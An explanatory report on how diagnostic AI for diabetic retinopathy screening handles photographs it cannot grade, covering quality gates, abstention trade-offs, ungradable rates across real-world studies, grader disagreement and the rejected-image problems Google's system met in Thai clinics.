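# How diagnostic AI should handle images it cannot reliably grade in real clinics

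## What does it mean for a diagnostic AI to call an image ungradable?

Diagnostic AI software takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding, such as whether signs of a disease are present. If the image falls below the standard the software requires for a diagnosis, the screen shows "ungradable" or "insufficient quality" instead, and the clinic has no answer for the patient. Most of what researchers know about ungradable images comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, because clinics have used diagnostic AI there for longer than almost anywhere else in medicine.

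### The disease and the photograph

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Small blood vessels bulge, bleed and leak fatty deposits. In the advanced stage, called proliferative, fragile new vessels grow on the retina and can bleed into the eye or pull the retina loose. Fluid can also swell the macula, the central patch that gives sharp vision. About 589 million people had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have some retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in the magazine Retinal Physician.

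Diabetic retinopathy can become advanced before a person notices any symptoms, and treatment works best before symptoms appear, so health services photograph the eyes of people who still see well. WHO's *Diabetic retinopathy screening*, a guide for planners, gives the purpose of screening as finding people at higher risk of sight-threatening disease early enough to treat them.

The image is a photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil with a fundus camera. England's programme widens the pupil with drops and takes two pictures of each eye, one centred on the fovea (the middle of the macula) and one on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Scotland's programme usually takes one picture without drops, as *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016* describes.

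Trained graders then look for lesions. In England they tick each feature on a form, and software turns the ticks into a grade. The NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme's *grading definitions for referable disease* run from R0 (no retinopathy) through R1 and R2 (pre-proliferative) to R3 (proliferative), with a separate grade, M1, for disease at the macula. People at R0 or R1 come back for routine screening. People with active R3 or the higher-risk form of R2 go to a hospital eye service. Disease severe enough to send to an eye specialist is called referable, and most screening AI looks only for that.

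Human graders dealt with bad photographs long before AI, and their rules are precise. In guidance updated in March 2026, the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme accepts a macular picture only if the centre of the fovea is more than two disc-widths from the edge and the fine, third-generation vessels are visible. If a grader sees referable disease in an inadequate picture, the patient still gets the referral grade. If the grader sees no disease or only mild changes, the software records a U, for ungradable. This makes sense because a haemorrhage in the sharp half of a photograph is evidence of disease even if the other half is blurred, while the absence of disease in the sharp half is little evidence that the blurred half is healthy.

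### One patient's visit

In 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first diagnostic AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which took place in ordinary primary care offices. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and had four hours of training.

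The operator takes two pictures of each eye of a patient with diabetes and submits all four. A quality gate, which is an algorithm separate from the one that looks for disease, checks within seconds whether the pictures show the right area of retina and whether focus, colour balance and exposure are good enough. If the pictures fail, the software indicates whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all. After three failed attempts, the patient gets drops to widen the pupils and waits up to half an hour, and the operator makes up to three more attempts.

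Once the pictures pass the quality check, the diagnostic algorithm runs detectors for individual lesions and combines their outputs into one result for the patient. In the trial, 65% of participants passed on the first set of pictures. About 24% needed dilating drops, and 33 of 852 still got no result.

The visit can therefore end in three ways. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*, if the device detects more than mild retinopathy, the doctor is told to refer the patient to an eye care professional, and if the result is negative, the advice is to screen again in 12 months. The third outcome is insufficient quality, for which the FDA's decision summary, reproduced on the device-regulation site Innolitics, requires an immediate retest or a referral. The summary also warns that patients who get no result even after the drops may have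 sight-threatening retinopathy or another problem, such as a cataract, and should see an eye care provider. A competing product, AEYE-DS, has the same three outputs, according to its Innolitics entry.

### Three reasons for having no result

"No result" covers situations that have little in common medically. The photograph may be bad, the eye may be impossible to photograph well, or the photograph may be fine but the model cannot classify it reliably.

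Bad photographs are the most familiar problem. The patient blinks, the room is too bright, the camera is slightly off-centre, or the pupil is small. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), an account of Google's fieldwork in Thai clinics, explains that blurs and dark areas can hide the anatomy needed for a definite result. The obvious remedy is to retake the photograph after repositioning the patient, dimming the lights or widening the pupils. For *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) ran the system at a German diabetes hospital without pupil-widening drops and measured pupils in 141 patients. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a diagnosis. The photographer's practice seems to matter too. One medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the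 fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one student and 86 patients, but the pattern is what one would expect of a manual skill.

Whether a photograph is too poor to grade is partly a matter of opinion. When ophthalmologists in the same study graded the photographs, they could read 5.1% that the software had rejected and rejected 2.8% that it had accepted.

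A cataract clouds the lens, which the camera has to photograph through, so another photograph will probably be just as foggy. In the 2018 IDx-DR trial, 35 of the 73 participants without a complete set of results had a cloudy lens or one that graders could not assess, compared with 85 of the 819 others. Dilating the pupils helps some of these patients. English screeners also take extra pictures around the cloudy patch and piece together a view of the retina, which the guidance calls "jig-sawing". If that fails, the patient needs another kind of examination, usually with a slit lamp, a microscope that lets a clinician look into the eye directly. A referral may also help whatever the state of the retina, since surgeons can remove cataracts.

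A model may also be unable to classify a sharp, well-lit photograph reliably. The disease may be on the line between mild and referable, or the picture may be unlike anything in the training data, for example because the patient has a rare condition or the clinic uses a different camera. An ordinary classifier handles unfamiliar pictures badly because it divides its probability among the categories it was trained on and reports the most likely one, however unfamiliar the picture is.

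*Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of a model trained on nine categories of retinal photograph. Given diseases from outside the nine, a standard model still named one of them, in some cases with high probability. The team then built a version that also produces an uncertainty score and sends any image above a threshold to a human. It flagged 87% of 1,380 photographs of unfamiliar diseases, so it missed about one in eight, and it flagged 89% of low-quality photographs. Flagging both is good for safety, but a high score could come from a blurred picture of a healthy eye or a clear picture of a rare disease. The operator should retake the blurred picture, but retaking the clear one won't help because that patient needs a person who can recognise the disease.

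A quality check alone does not catch this kind of case. Under the IDx-DR trial's protocol, every set of pictures that passed the quality check received a disease result. Eleven participants had an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and the software reported that six of them did not have more-than-mild retinopathy. Those results may well have been correct about retinopathy, and the FDA's labelling states explicitly that the device does not screen for glaucoma, but the results gave those six people no reason to have their optic nerves checked.

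### Who sees the image next

What "no result" means for a patient depends on whether a human was going to look at the image anyway. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the categories that US medical billing uses. Assistive software points something out for a physician to interpret. Augmentative software measures or analyses, but the physician still interprets. Autonomous software draws the clinical conclusion itself, as in retinal screening. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* describes the same distinction for chest X-rays. An assistive tool shows the radiologist the probability that something is abnormal, while an autonomous one writes the report on a normal X-ray without the radiologist.

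Researchers have evaluated an intermediate arrangement for England, in which AI does the first sort. Human graders then review every image set that the software marks positive, plus a random tenth of the negatives, according to Retinal Physician. A human review of an image that the AI has processed is called an over-read.

In a programme with human graders, the graders can add an ungradable photograph to their existing queue. A primary care office with an autonomous system may have nobody on site who can read a retinal photograph, in which case the patient leaves with a referral and has to go to an appointment elsewhere.

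### The terms, and the trade-off

In an invented example, a clinic screens 100 people, 20 of whom have referable disease. The software abstains on 10 of the 100, meaning that it returns no diagnosis, whatever the reason. It diagnoses the other 90, so its coverage is 90%.

Of those 90 people, 17 have the disease, and the software catches 15. Its sensitivity, the share of diseased people it correctly flags, is therefore 88%. It correctly clears 66 of the 73 people without the disease, a specificity of 90%. In total it makes nine mistakes, two missed cases and seven false alarms. Its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it diagnoses, is therefore 10%. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 242,000 retinal photographs, also uses coverage and risk to compare methods of abstaining.

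Apart from coverage, those percentages leave out the ten people without a diagnosis, three of whom have the disease. Their diagnosis depends on deferral, which is whatever follows abstention: a retake, a human grader or a specialist. With the same software, the clinic finds 18 of its 20 cases if all ten people reach someone who examines them properly, and 15 if nobody follows them up.

*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 79.6% per eye for a successor to IDx-DR tested on a cheaper handheld camera. Counting every eye with an insufficient-quality result as a mistake lowered the sensitivity to 64.5%. The lower figure is deliberately harsh because the system referred those patients to an eye care provider, and it would be a fair estimate only if none of them went.

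Suppose the clinic relaxes the standard for a gradable image, so that the software declines to grade images from 2 people instead of 10. The eight additional cases it grades are harder than average, and it does worse on them.

| | Strict gate | Loose gate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a diagnosis (coverage) | 90 | 98 |
| Diseased patients wrongly cleared | 2 | 3 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 7 | 9 |
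| Selective risk | 10% | 12% |
| Patients flagged or without a result | 32 | 27 |

The loose gate sends five fewer people elsewhere but clears one more person who has the disease. Which gate is better depends on things outside the software, such as how long patients wait for a specialist and how many actually make the trip.

All of this assumes that the cases set aside are the ones the software would have got wrong, which is not guaranteed. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) tested abstention on APTOS, a public set of retinal photographs. Setting aside the 73 most uncertain of 366 cases left no missed disease among the rest. The paper also tested an APTOS-trained model on a different collection, DDR, again setting aside about a fifth of the cases. The model missed disease in 519 of the cases it accepted, because its uncertainty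 scores were poor at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

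## How often do AI screening tools fail to grade an image, and why do the figures vary?

In published studies, the share of patients whose images the AI could not grade ranges from zero to more than a third. Some of this variation comes from the patients themselves, since some clinics see older people with cloudier eyes. Much of it comes from differences in what the researchers counted, how many attempts they allowed the photographer and how strict the software was.

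The largest audit of routine use, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), sampled one photograph each from 4,537 people screened in southern India with ARDA, a system developed by Google. Three US ophthalmologists graded every photograph. In Germany, Hunfeld and colleagues tested IDx-DR on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital. *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) then tested both IDx-DR and a competitor, RetCAD, on photographs of 1,716 patients from the same hospital. The two German papers are one body of evidence because their recruitment periods overlap.

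Drinkwater, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ARDA, RetCAD and the Singaporean system SELENA+ on the same 188 photographs from the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, in *A Real-World Comparison of Three Deep-Learning Systems for Diabetic Retinopathy*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AEYE-DS and has company authors. *Real-world integration of an autonomous artificial intelligence system for diabetic retinopathy screening* (Gil, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the same system from a hospital endocrinology clinic.

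In two smaller studies, humans checked the quality of photographs that the AI had processed. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) is from Punjab, and *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) is from Danish general practice. The last source is a scoping review, *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025).

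| Study | Tool | Where | Camera | Pupil drops | Unit counted | Share without a grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brant and colleagues | ARDA | India, 45 sites | Topcon, CrystalVue or Forus | If first photographs failed | Images, one per patient (4,537) | AI 20.9%; human graders 13.1% |
| Hunfeld and colleagues | IDx-DR | Germany, diabetes hospital | Topcon or Zeiss | None | Patients (875) | 26.1% rejected; another 10.5% had no image |
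| Poschkamp and colleagues | IDx-DR | Same hospital | Topcon or Zeiss | None | Patients (1,716) | 25.5% rejected; another 7.8% had no full set of images |
| Poschkamp and colleagues | RetCAD | Same hospital | Topcon or Zeiss | None | Patients (1,716) | 7.0% flagged in at least one eye; another 5.7% had no image |
| Drinkwater and colleagues | ARDA, RetCAD, SELENA+ | Western Australia | Topcon Maestro2 | As needed | Images (188) | 2.1%, 4.8% and 12.8%; human graders 7.4% |
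| Gil and colleagues | AEYE-DS | Endocrinology clinic | Topcon NW500 | None | Patients (256) | 4.3% |
| Dvey-Aharon and colleagues | AEYE-DS | Trials in the US and Israel | Topcon NW400; Optomed Aurora (handheld) | After three failed attempts | Patients (about 1,200) | About 1% |
| Duggal and colleagues | "AI-3" | Punjab, health centre | Forus 3nethra Classic | None | Eyes (686) | AI under 1%; human graders 7.3% |
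| Krogh and colleagues | RetinaLyze | Denmark, 10 general practices | Rodenstock FundusScope | None | Images (183 patients) | AI 0%; human graders 18.6% |
| Tran and colleagues | Several | Review | Various | Varied | Images | 3% to 24% |

The review's range comes from only three of the 18 studies that Tran and colleagues included. Elsewhere in the same review, software in a German general practice rejected 36% of images. In a Taiwanese hospital, only 69% of photographs were good enough to analyse, even though a trained technician took them in a dark room.

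### Images, eyes and patients

A clinic can correctly report several failure rates for the same visits, depending on whether it counts photographs, eyes or patients. Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, studied a mobile clinic in Dominica where a human grader found 20 of 587 patients ungradable in one eye and 52 in both. The failure rate was 12% of patients if one ungradable eye was enough to count, 9% if both eyes had to be ungradable, and 11% of eyes.

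The share of patients counted as ungradable can depend heavily on the definition used. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* describes 700 patients photographed with a handheld camera and without pupil-dilating drops. In 31% of them, at least one grader could not read at least one eye. In 12%, neither grader could read either eye.

The software's rules can also leave a patient without a result because of one bad picture. EyeArt, another authorised system, needs two photographs of each eye and cannot analyse one eye alone, so one ungradable eye makes both ungradable. In *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study from Oslo, the researchers avoided this by uploading one eye's pictures as if they belonged to both eyes. IDx-DR needs all four pictures. Poschkamp and colleagues had 35 patients (2.1%)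 with some photographs but not the full set, whom RetCAD could grade but IDx-DR could not.

AEYE-DS needs only one picture per eye, or two per patient. If each picture had an independent 5% chance of failing, a test that needs four pictures would fail for 19% of patients, compared with 10% for a test that needs two. In practice, failures cluster in patients whose eyes are hard to photograph, so requiring more pictures raises the failure rate by less than this.

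The share of images that cannot be graded also depends on what the grader is looking for. The ophthalmologists in the Indian audit could not grade 13.1% of the photographs for retinopathy and 18.1% for swelling at the macula.

The share of patients who left without an answer may be higher or lower than ARDA's 20.9%. The sites took up to three photographs per eye, and Brant and colleagues do not say whether their sample could include failed photographs that the operator then replaced. If it could, the share of patients without a grade would be lower. But the sites referred anyone with even one ungradable eye, which pushes the patient figure up. The audit also dropped photographs on which the three ophthalmologists could not reach a consensus, and those may well have been among the less clear ones.

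### Drops and second attempts

Pupil drops greatly reduce grading failures. In the handheld study, the share of patients with at least one unreadable eye fell from 31% to 11% after drops, and the share with two eyes that neither grader could read fell from 12% to 1%.

*Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* reviews 1,052 consecutive primary care patients in the US whose clinic used reflex dilation, meaning staff gave drops only when the first photographs were ungradable. According to Tran and colleagues, IDx-DR could grade only 55% of them without drops. The review also cites a US trial of EyeArt. At primary care sites, where most operators had never photographed an eye, the software could grade 90% on the first attempt and 97% once staff could use drops where needed.

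At the German hospital, where no patients were given drops, Hunfeld and colleagues also barred operators from retaking a picture after IDx-DR had rejected it, partly to compare the operators fairly and partly to imitate a busy office. They accept that retakes would have lowered the failure rate. The first-attempt rate was 36.6% of patients, counting those whose pictures were rejected and those who had no pictures. In the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, 35% failed on the first set of pictures, so the German result is hardly evidence that the product does worse in ordinary use than it did in its trial.

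### Cameras and operators

There is only limited evidence that AI screening tools fail more often with handheld cameras, though one would expect them to because the operator has to hold the camera steady. The EyeCheckup system gave a result for 96.6% of cases on a handheld Optomed Aurora and 100% on two tabletop cameras, according to *Assessment of Correlation Between Diabetic Retinopathy and Metabolic Biomarkers Using Artificial Intelligence*. The figure for AEYE-DS was about 99% on both the Aurora and a tabletop Topcon.

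Differences between tabletop models may be just as large. At the German hospital, operators got no usable set of images from 40% of the 47 patients they photographed with a Zeiss camera, compared with 10.5% of patients overall. Hunfeld and colleagues did not adjust for differences between those 47 patients and the others, so the camera may not be the cause. Tran and colleagues found four studies in which the camera model did not affect gradability and one in which it did.

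At the German hospital, IDx-DR rejected similar shares of two nurses' patients, 26.4% and 23.6%. But the first nurse got no image at all from 15.8% of patients, and the second from only 3.3%. When an operator gives up on a difficult eye, that patient counts as "no image" instead of "rejected by the AI". A study that reports only the software's rejections leaves out these patients, who are probably the hardest to photograph.

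Conditions in the room also affect how many images can be graded. In Punjab, uncontrolled lighting and power problems made 26% of images ungradable. The team sealed the windows, sat patients in the dark for at least two minutes so that their pupils would widen naturally, and reinforced the equipment. Duggal and colleagues report that 95.6% of images were gradable after these and other changes.

### Older eyes

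Age is the best-documented patient factor. In the Indian audit, ARDA could not grade 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, compared with 14.9% from people aged 60 or younger. In Germany, the mean age was 46 for patients IDx-DR diagnosed, 61 for those whose images it rejected, and 64 for those with no image. Tran and colleagues report a smaller gap at the US clinic that used reflex dilation, where 94% of images were gradable in patients under 70 and 85% in those over 70.

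The likely reasons are that pupils narrow and lenses cloud with age. At the German hospital, IDx-DR rejected the images of 61% of the 18 patients whose records noted that a cataract obscured the view of the right eye. That group is very small, but six studies in the scoping review also attributed poor images to cataracts or other cloudiness. Brant and colleagues suspected the same causes but took no pictures of the front of the eye, so they could not check.

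Even with the same software and cameras, a clinic's ungradable rate can vary substantially with its patients' ages. About a third of the people in the Indian audit were over 60. If ARDA's two age-specific rates held in a clinic where 70% of patients were over 60, the overall rate would be 27% instead of 21%.

### How strict the gate is

Poschkamp and colleagues gave two products the same photographs, which is the cleanest way to see the effect of the quality gate. IDx-DR rejected 438 of the 1,716 patients, while RetCAD flagged at least one eye in 120 patients.

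IDx-DR was only slightly stricter than an ophthalmologist who looked at the same photographs. It graded those of 1,145 patients, and the ophthalmologist could analyse those of 1,217. RetCAD, unlike the other tools, produces a disease score whatever the image quality. It also scores quality from 0 to 100 and recommends referral below 25. Among 260 eyes whose image quality an ophthalmologist rated, those rated uninterpretable had an average RetCAD quality score of 32, which is above the cut-off.

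At the manufacturer's settings, RetCAD missed more-than-mild retinopathy in 80 patients, while IDx-DR missed it in 18 of the smaller number it graded. RetCAD's looser image-quality check doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two products also draw the line between mild and moderate disease differently. When the researchers lowered RetCAD's referral threshold, with the same images and the same quality check, its sensitivity rose from 70% to 94% and its specificity fell from 94% to 69%. They chose the new threshold using the same patients they tested it on, so the 94% sensitivity is probably an overestimate.

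In the Pilbara, ophthalmologists could grade 13 of the 24 photographs that SELENA+ rejected, which suggests that its image-quality check was stricter than necessary. They could grade none of the four that ARDA rejected. But they found 14 photographs ungradable in total, so ARDA had graded ten that they could not.

ARDA was therefore stricter than human graders in India and more lenient than human graders in Australia. However, the human graders were different people, and the Pilbara numbers are small and came from a highly automated camera. Brant and colleagues also say that they set their image-quality gate to favour accurate diagnosis by passing on only better images, and that an institution could in principle adjust it. A published rate of ungradable images therefore describes the software version and gate setting used in that paper.

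### The near-100% figures

The headline of AEYE Health's press release *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) includes "99% Imageability", meaning that the software returned a result for 99% of patients. That figure is accurate for the trials that Dvey-Aharon and colleagues describe. As in the IDx-DR trial, novice operators had up to three attempts before pupil-dilating drops and three after. Between 10% and 12% of participants needed the drops.

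The trials also excluded people with blurred vision or vision loss that glasses could not correct, a previous diagnosis of retinopathy, or a history of retinal surgery or laser treatment. The vision criterion would have kept out many people with bad cataracts. Other studies are even more selective. The study in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* gave everyone eye drops and excluded patients with mature cataracts or poor cooperation.

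Gil and colleagues got a result for 245 of 256 patients (95.7%) in their endocrinology clinic without using drops. The trials had succeeded with only 88% to 90% of participants before giving drops. The clinic did slightly better, perhaps because it had a newer camera. Like the trials, it invited only people without previously reported retinopathy, so we can learn little from either figure about older patients with established eye disease.

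Rates this low are unusual outside the company's trials. *Validation of an Automated Screening System for Diabetic Retinopathy* found that no diagnosis was possible in 11.6% of 3,520 patients from ten primary care centres. In the AEYE-DS trials, however, researchers checked the software's answers against a separate set of professional photographs taken through widened pupils. Its sensitivity was 92% to 93%, though with wide margins of error. If the software had been accepting many unusable images, this comparison should have shown it.

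### Graders disagree about what is readable

Whether an image is gradable is partly a matter of opinion, so there is no fixed truth against which to judge a tool's decision to accept or reject it. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, Liu, Rajamanickam and colleagues (2019) gave 100 cases from a US remote-screening programme to three readers who had completed the same training course. The retina specialist called 3% of the cases ungradable, the optometrist 17% and the general ophthalmologist 27%. Only 65 cases were gradable by all three readers.

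Individual readers were also inconsistent. The researchers slipped in ten repeat cases, and the general ophthalmologist gave the same verdict on gradability both times in six of them, the retina specialist in eight and the optometrist in nine. Ten cases are too few to rank the readers, but the result shows that some of the disagreement is noise. Liu and colleagues think the specialist called fewer images ungradable perhaps because of more practice at reading eyes in poor conditions. Without full eye examinations for comparison, the specialist could equally have been overconfident.

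In Denmark, two experienced quality controllers agreed on 89% of photographs. Most photographs were fine, and two people who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for this, was only 0.53 on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

When software and human graders disagree about whether an image is gradable, specialists sometimes side with the software. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested a Google algorithm on 29,943 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The algorithm, the local grader or both marked 4,595 of them as ungradable. The researchers sent a sample of the photographs on which the two disagreed to retina specialists, who sided with the algorithm 70.9% of the time and with the local grader 29.0%. On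 gradability for macular swelling, however, the specialists sided with each about equally often.

In the German general practice from the scoping review, the software rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Without a follow-up examination, such a comparison can show only that the software was stricter than that ophthalmologist, and another ophthalmologist might have rejected 27%.

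### Gates that let bad pictures through

In Punjab, some tools rejected too few images. Duggal and colleagues invited five companies to have their software tested on photographs from public clinics. One declined, and another dropped out after interim results showed low specificity. The other three products were each tested on 500 eyes. Two of them graded every eye, while the human grader found 16 ungradable. The team chose the best performer, labelled AI-3, and its maker spent four months adding features such as severity stages and referral advice. An optometrist then used it on 343 patients at a community health centre.

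AI-3 graded 682 of the 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 eyes ungradable, with a senior specialist settling disagreements. AI-3 flagged four of those 50 (8%) and graded the other 46. Twenty-one of the 50 eyes had cataracts, a problem that a gate should catch, but AI-3 flagged none of them.

Some of the paper's accuracy figures don't match its counts, and correcting them makes the result worse. The reported sensitivity for any retinopathy is 99.6% and the specificity is 64.7%, and the researchers suggest that cataracts caused false alarms. But AI-3 found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so AI-3 cannot have caught more than 66% of them. The two percentages appear to have been swapped. Reversing them fits the counts, and would mean that AI-3 missed about a third of the eyes with retinopathy and raised hardly any false alarms. The reported kappa for gradability,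 0.69, also looks wrong, since the counts give about 0.14. The human graders could not read 46 eyes, so there is no human diagnosis against which to check AI-3's grades for them.

Krogh and colleagues found the same thing in Denmark. RetinaLyze can return a grey result for insufficient quality, and staff were supposed to retake the photograph when it did. None of the photographs in the study carried a grey result, yet the quality controllers judged 68 (18.6%) ungradable. A photograph counted as ungradable if either controller objected, which raises the figure somewhat. Four of the poor photographs in the accuracy analysis came from eyes with retinopathy, and RetinaLyze reported two of them as clear.

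RetinaLyze counts red lesions, so it reports no changes if blur has hidden them. Newer systems learn from whole images and are less crude, but they have the same basic problem if nothing stops bad images from reaching them. A low ungradable rate can therefore mean that the photographs were good or that the quality check missed bad ones. To find out which, someone has to look at a sample of the images the software accepted.

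The Dominican study suggests what happens when software grades images without a quality check. The software, Medios, has a check that prompts the operator to retake a poor photograph, but Kemp and colleagues ran it only after the clinics had finished, so that it would not influence the human grader. It graded every image. The human grader could not read either eye in 52 patients, all of whom needed to see an ophthalmologist, but the software cleared 20 of them.

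## What happened when clinics in Thailand used an AI that rejected poor images?

Software that accepts nearly every photograph can clear patients whose images no human could grade. Google's retinal AI had a stricter standard for image quality, and Thai clinics were the first to use it in ordinary screening, beginning in late 2018. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months, watched nurses screen people with diabetes, and interviewed the nurses about the software. Google was studying its own product, but many of the findings are unflattering, which makes them easier to believe.

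### Screening before the AI

Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). The health ministry wanted clinics to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. From 2015 to 2017, clinics screened only about 40%, according to *Implementation of an Integrated System of Artificial Intelligence and Referral Tracking*, a trial registration from Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, which worked with Google.

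A nurse photographed the patient's eyes during a check-up and took a first look at the pictures. Nurses varied in how well they could read them. Most told Beede and colleagues that they felt comfortable spotting retinopathy but could not tell how severe it was. One nurse said of abnormal pictures, "I don't know what to call it."

An ophthalmologist or retina specialist, usually elsewhere, therefore decided whether to refer each patient. Nurses emailed normal-looking photographs in batches, each covering several weeks of screening, and typically heard back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message instead. Those answers usually took days but sometimes came within hours.

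MIT Technology Review reports that the old process took up to ten weeks. That is compatible with a reply time of one or two weeks, since a photograph could wait several weeks before the nurse sent the batch.

Under this system, a specialist looked at a blurred photograph along with the others and decided whether the patient should come in for an examination. The patient might wait a long time for that decision, but did not have to travel in the meantime.

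With the AI, the nurse could in principle have a result in less than ten minutes, while the patient was still in the clinic.

### How rejected photographs disrupted the clinics

The problems usually began with the photograph. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. A bright room makes pupils narrow, so less of the camera's light gets in and out of the eye, and parts of the picture come out dark. The team in Punjab sealed the windows and let patients sit in the dark, but a clinic can only do this if it has a room to darken.

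Google trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, designed it to reject images below a set standard. It rejected more than a fifth of the images from the Thai clinics, according to MIT Technology Review. Brant and colleagues later found a similar rate, 20.9%, for Google's software in India, so the Thai clinics do not seem to have been unusually bad at taking photographs. Beede and colleagues describe a mismatch between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

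When the software rejected a picture, nurses sometimes retook it or tried to edit it. A retake does little good if the room is still too bright. Editing is worse, because brightening a dark photograph might get it past a quality check but cannot recover detail the camera never captured.

The software ran on remote servers, so nurses had to upload every photograph, and several clinics had poor internet connections. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. That is five patients an hour, and nurses were used to screening dozens. Rejected images added to the delay because every retake meant another upload. Some patients wasted a visit regardless of the quality of their photographs, because connection problems forced clinics to reschedule their appointments, as NZ Optics' *Adding a human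 perspective to AI* notes in its summary of the research.

Patients whose photographs still failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This is a substantial burden for someone who has no car or who loses a day's pay by missing work. Under the old system, these patients would have gone home and had to travel only if a specialist had looked at the photograph and asked for an examination.

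The rejections burdened patients because the trial required a referral for everyone with an ungradable image. That rule would be hard to follow across a country with so few specialists. If clinics met the ministry's target of screening 2.7 million people a year and referred just one in ten because of a bad photograph, they would create 270,000 extra appointments, or 1,350 for each of the 200 retina specialists. General ophthalmologists could see many of these patients, but they have other work too, and people with advanced retinopathy need some of the same appointments.

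The software helped when it accepted the photographs. Nurses could tell patients about a positive result immediately and with confidence, and referrals for disease happened sooner, according to Beede, who led the fieldwork. Beede told MIT Technology Review that the tool made one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, "unstoppable".

### Why nurses objected

Nurses were most frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye, because they believed the patient would be making a pointless trip.

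Part of the disagreement was about what counts as a readable picture. Beede points out that for clinicians this depends partly on their equipment and experience. A nurse who sees slightly dim photographs from the same camera every day gets used to them, but the software applied one standard to all the clinics.

The nurse and the software also used different criteria. A nurse could be right that a half-dark photograph showed no disease, but the gate, like the English grading rules, required enough visible retina to rule disease out.

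I would not want a nurse's first impression to be the only check on a rejected photograph, and it never was under the old system. Most people who come for screening don't have disease that needs a specialist, so a nurse who thought a patient was fine would usually have been right, even without looking at the photograph. In an earlier comparison on stored Thai photographs, the screening programme's own staff caught about 73% of the people who needed referral and the AI caught 95%, according to Rajavithi Hospital's registration. Those photographs were presumably better than the ones the software rejected in the clinics.

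Before the software arrived, several nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors at their clinics dismissed their readings of photographs, and that the AI's results might prove the nurses right. Others hoped to improve by comparing their own assessments with the software's. When the software rejected an image, the nurses had no result to use for either purpose.

Some nurses went further and discouraged patients from joining the study. They worried about the time, money and travel that an on-the-spot referral would require, according to NZ Optics. Their worry was reasonable, because even participants with healthy eyes had a real chance of having to travel because of a bad photograph.

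It also makes the results harder to interpret. If nurses mainly steered away people who would have struggled to reach a specialist, the remaining patients were those who found referral easiest, and the study would understate the burden on everyone else.

### Specialists review the rejected images

In response to the fieldwork, the team changed the trial's protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, instead of the patient being referred automatically. Beede writes that this helped make sure a referral was necessary and reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety.

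There are two reasons to expect this to work. Specialists can read some photographs that software rejects, as the ophthalmologists in Germany and the Pilbara did. The records also contain information that the software never had. For example, a specialist might reasonably worry less about a slightly blurred picture from someone with recently diagnosed diabetes and a clear examination last year than about an equally blurred one from someone who has had poorly controlled diabetes for 20 years.

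When the AI rejects a photograph, the patient goes back to waiting for a remote specialist, which is the delay the AI was supposed to remove. However, the specialist now has to review only the rejected photographs promptly, instead of every photograph from the clinic.

Beede does not report how many referrals the change prevented, or how many patients cleared by the specialists later turned out to have disease. The case for the new protocol therefore rests on its logic and on what the researchers saw in the clinics.

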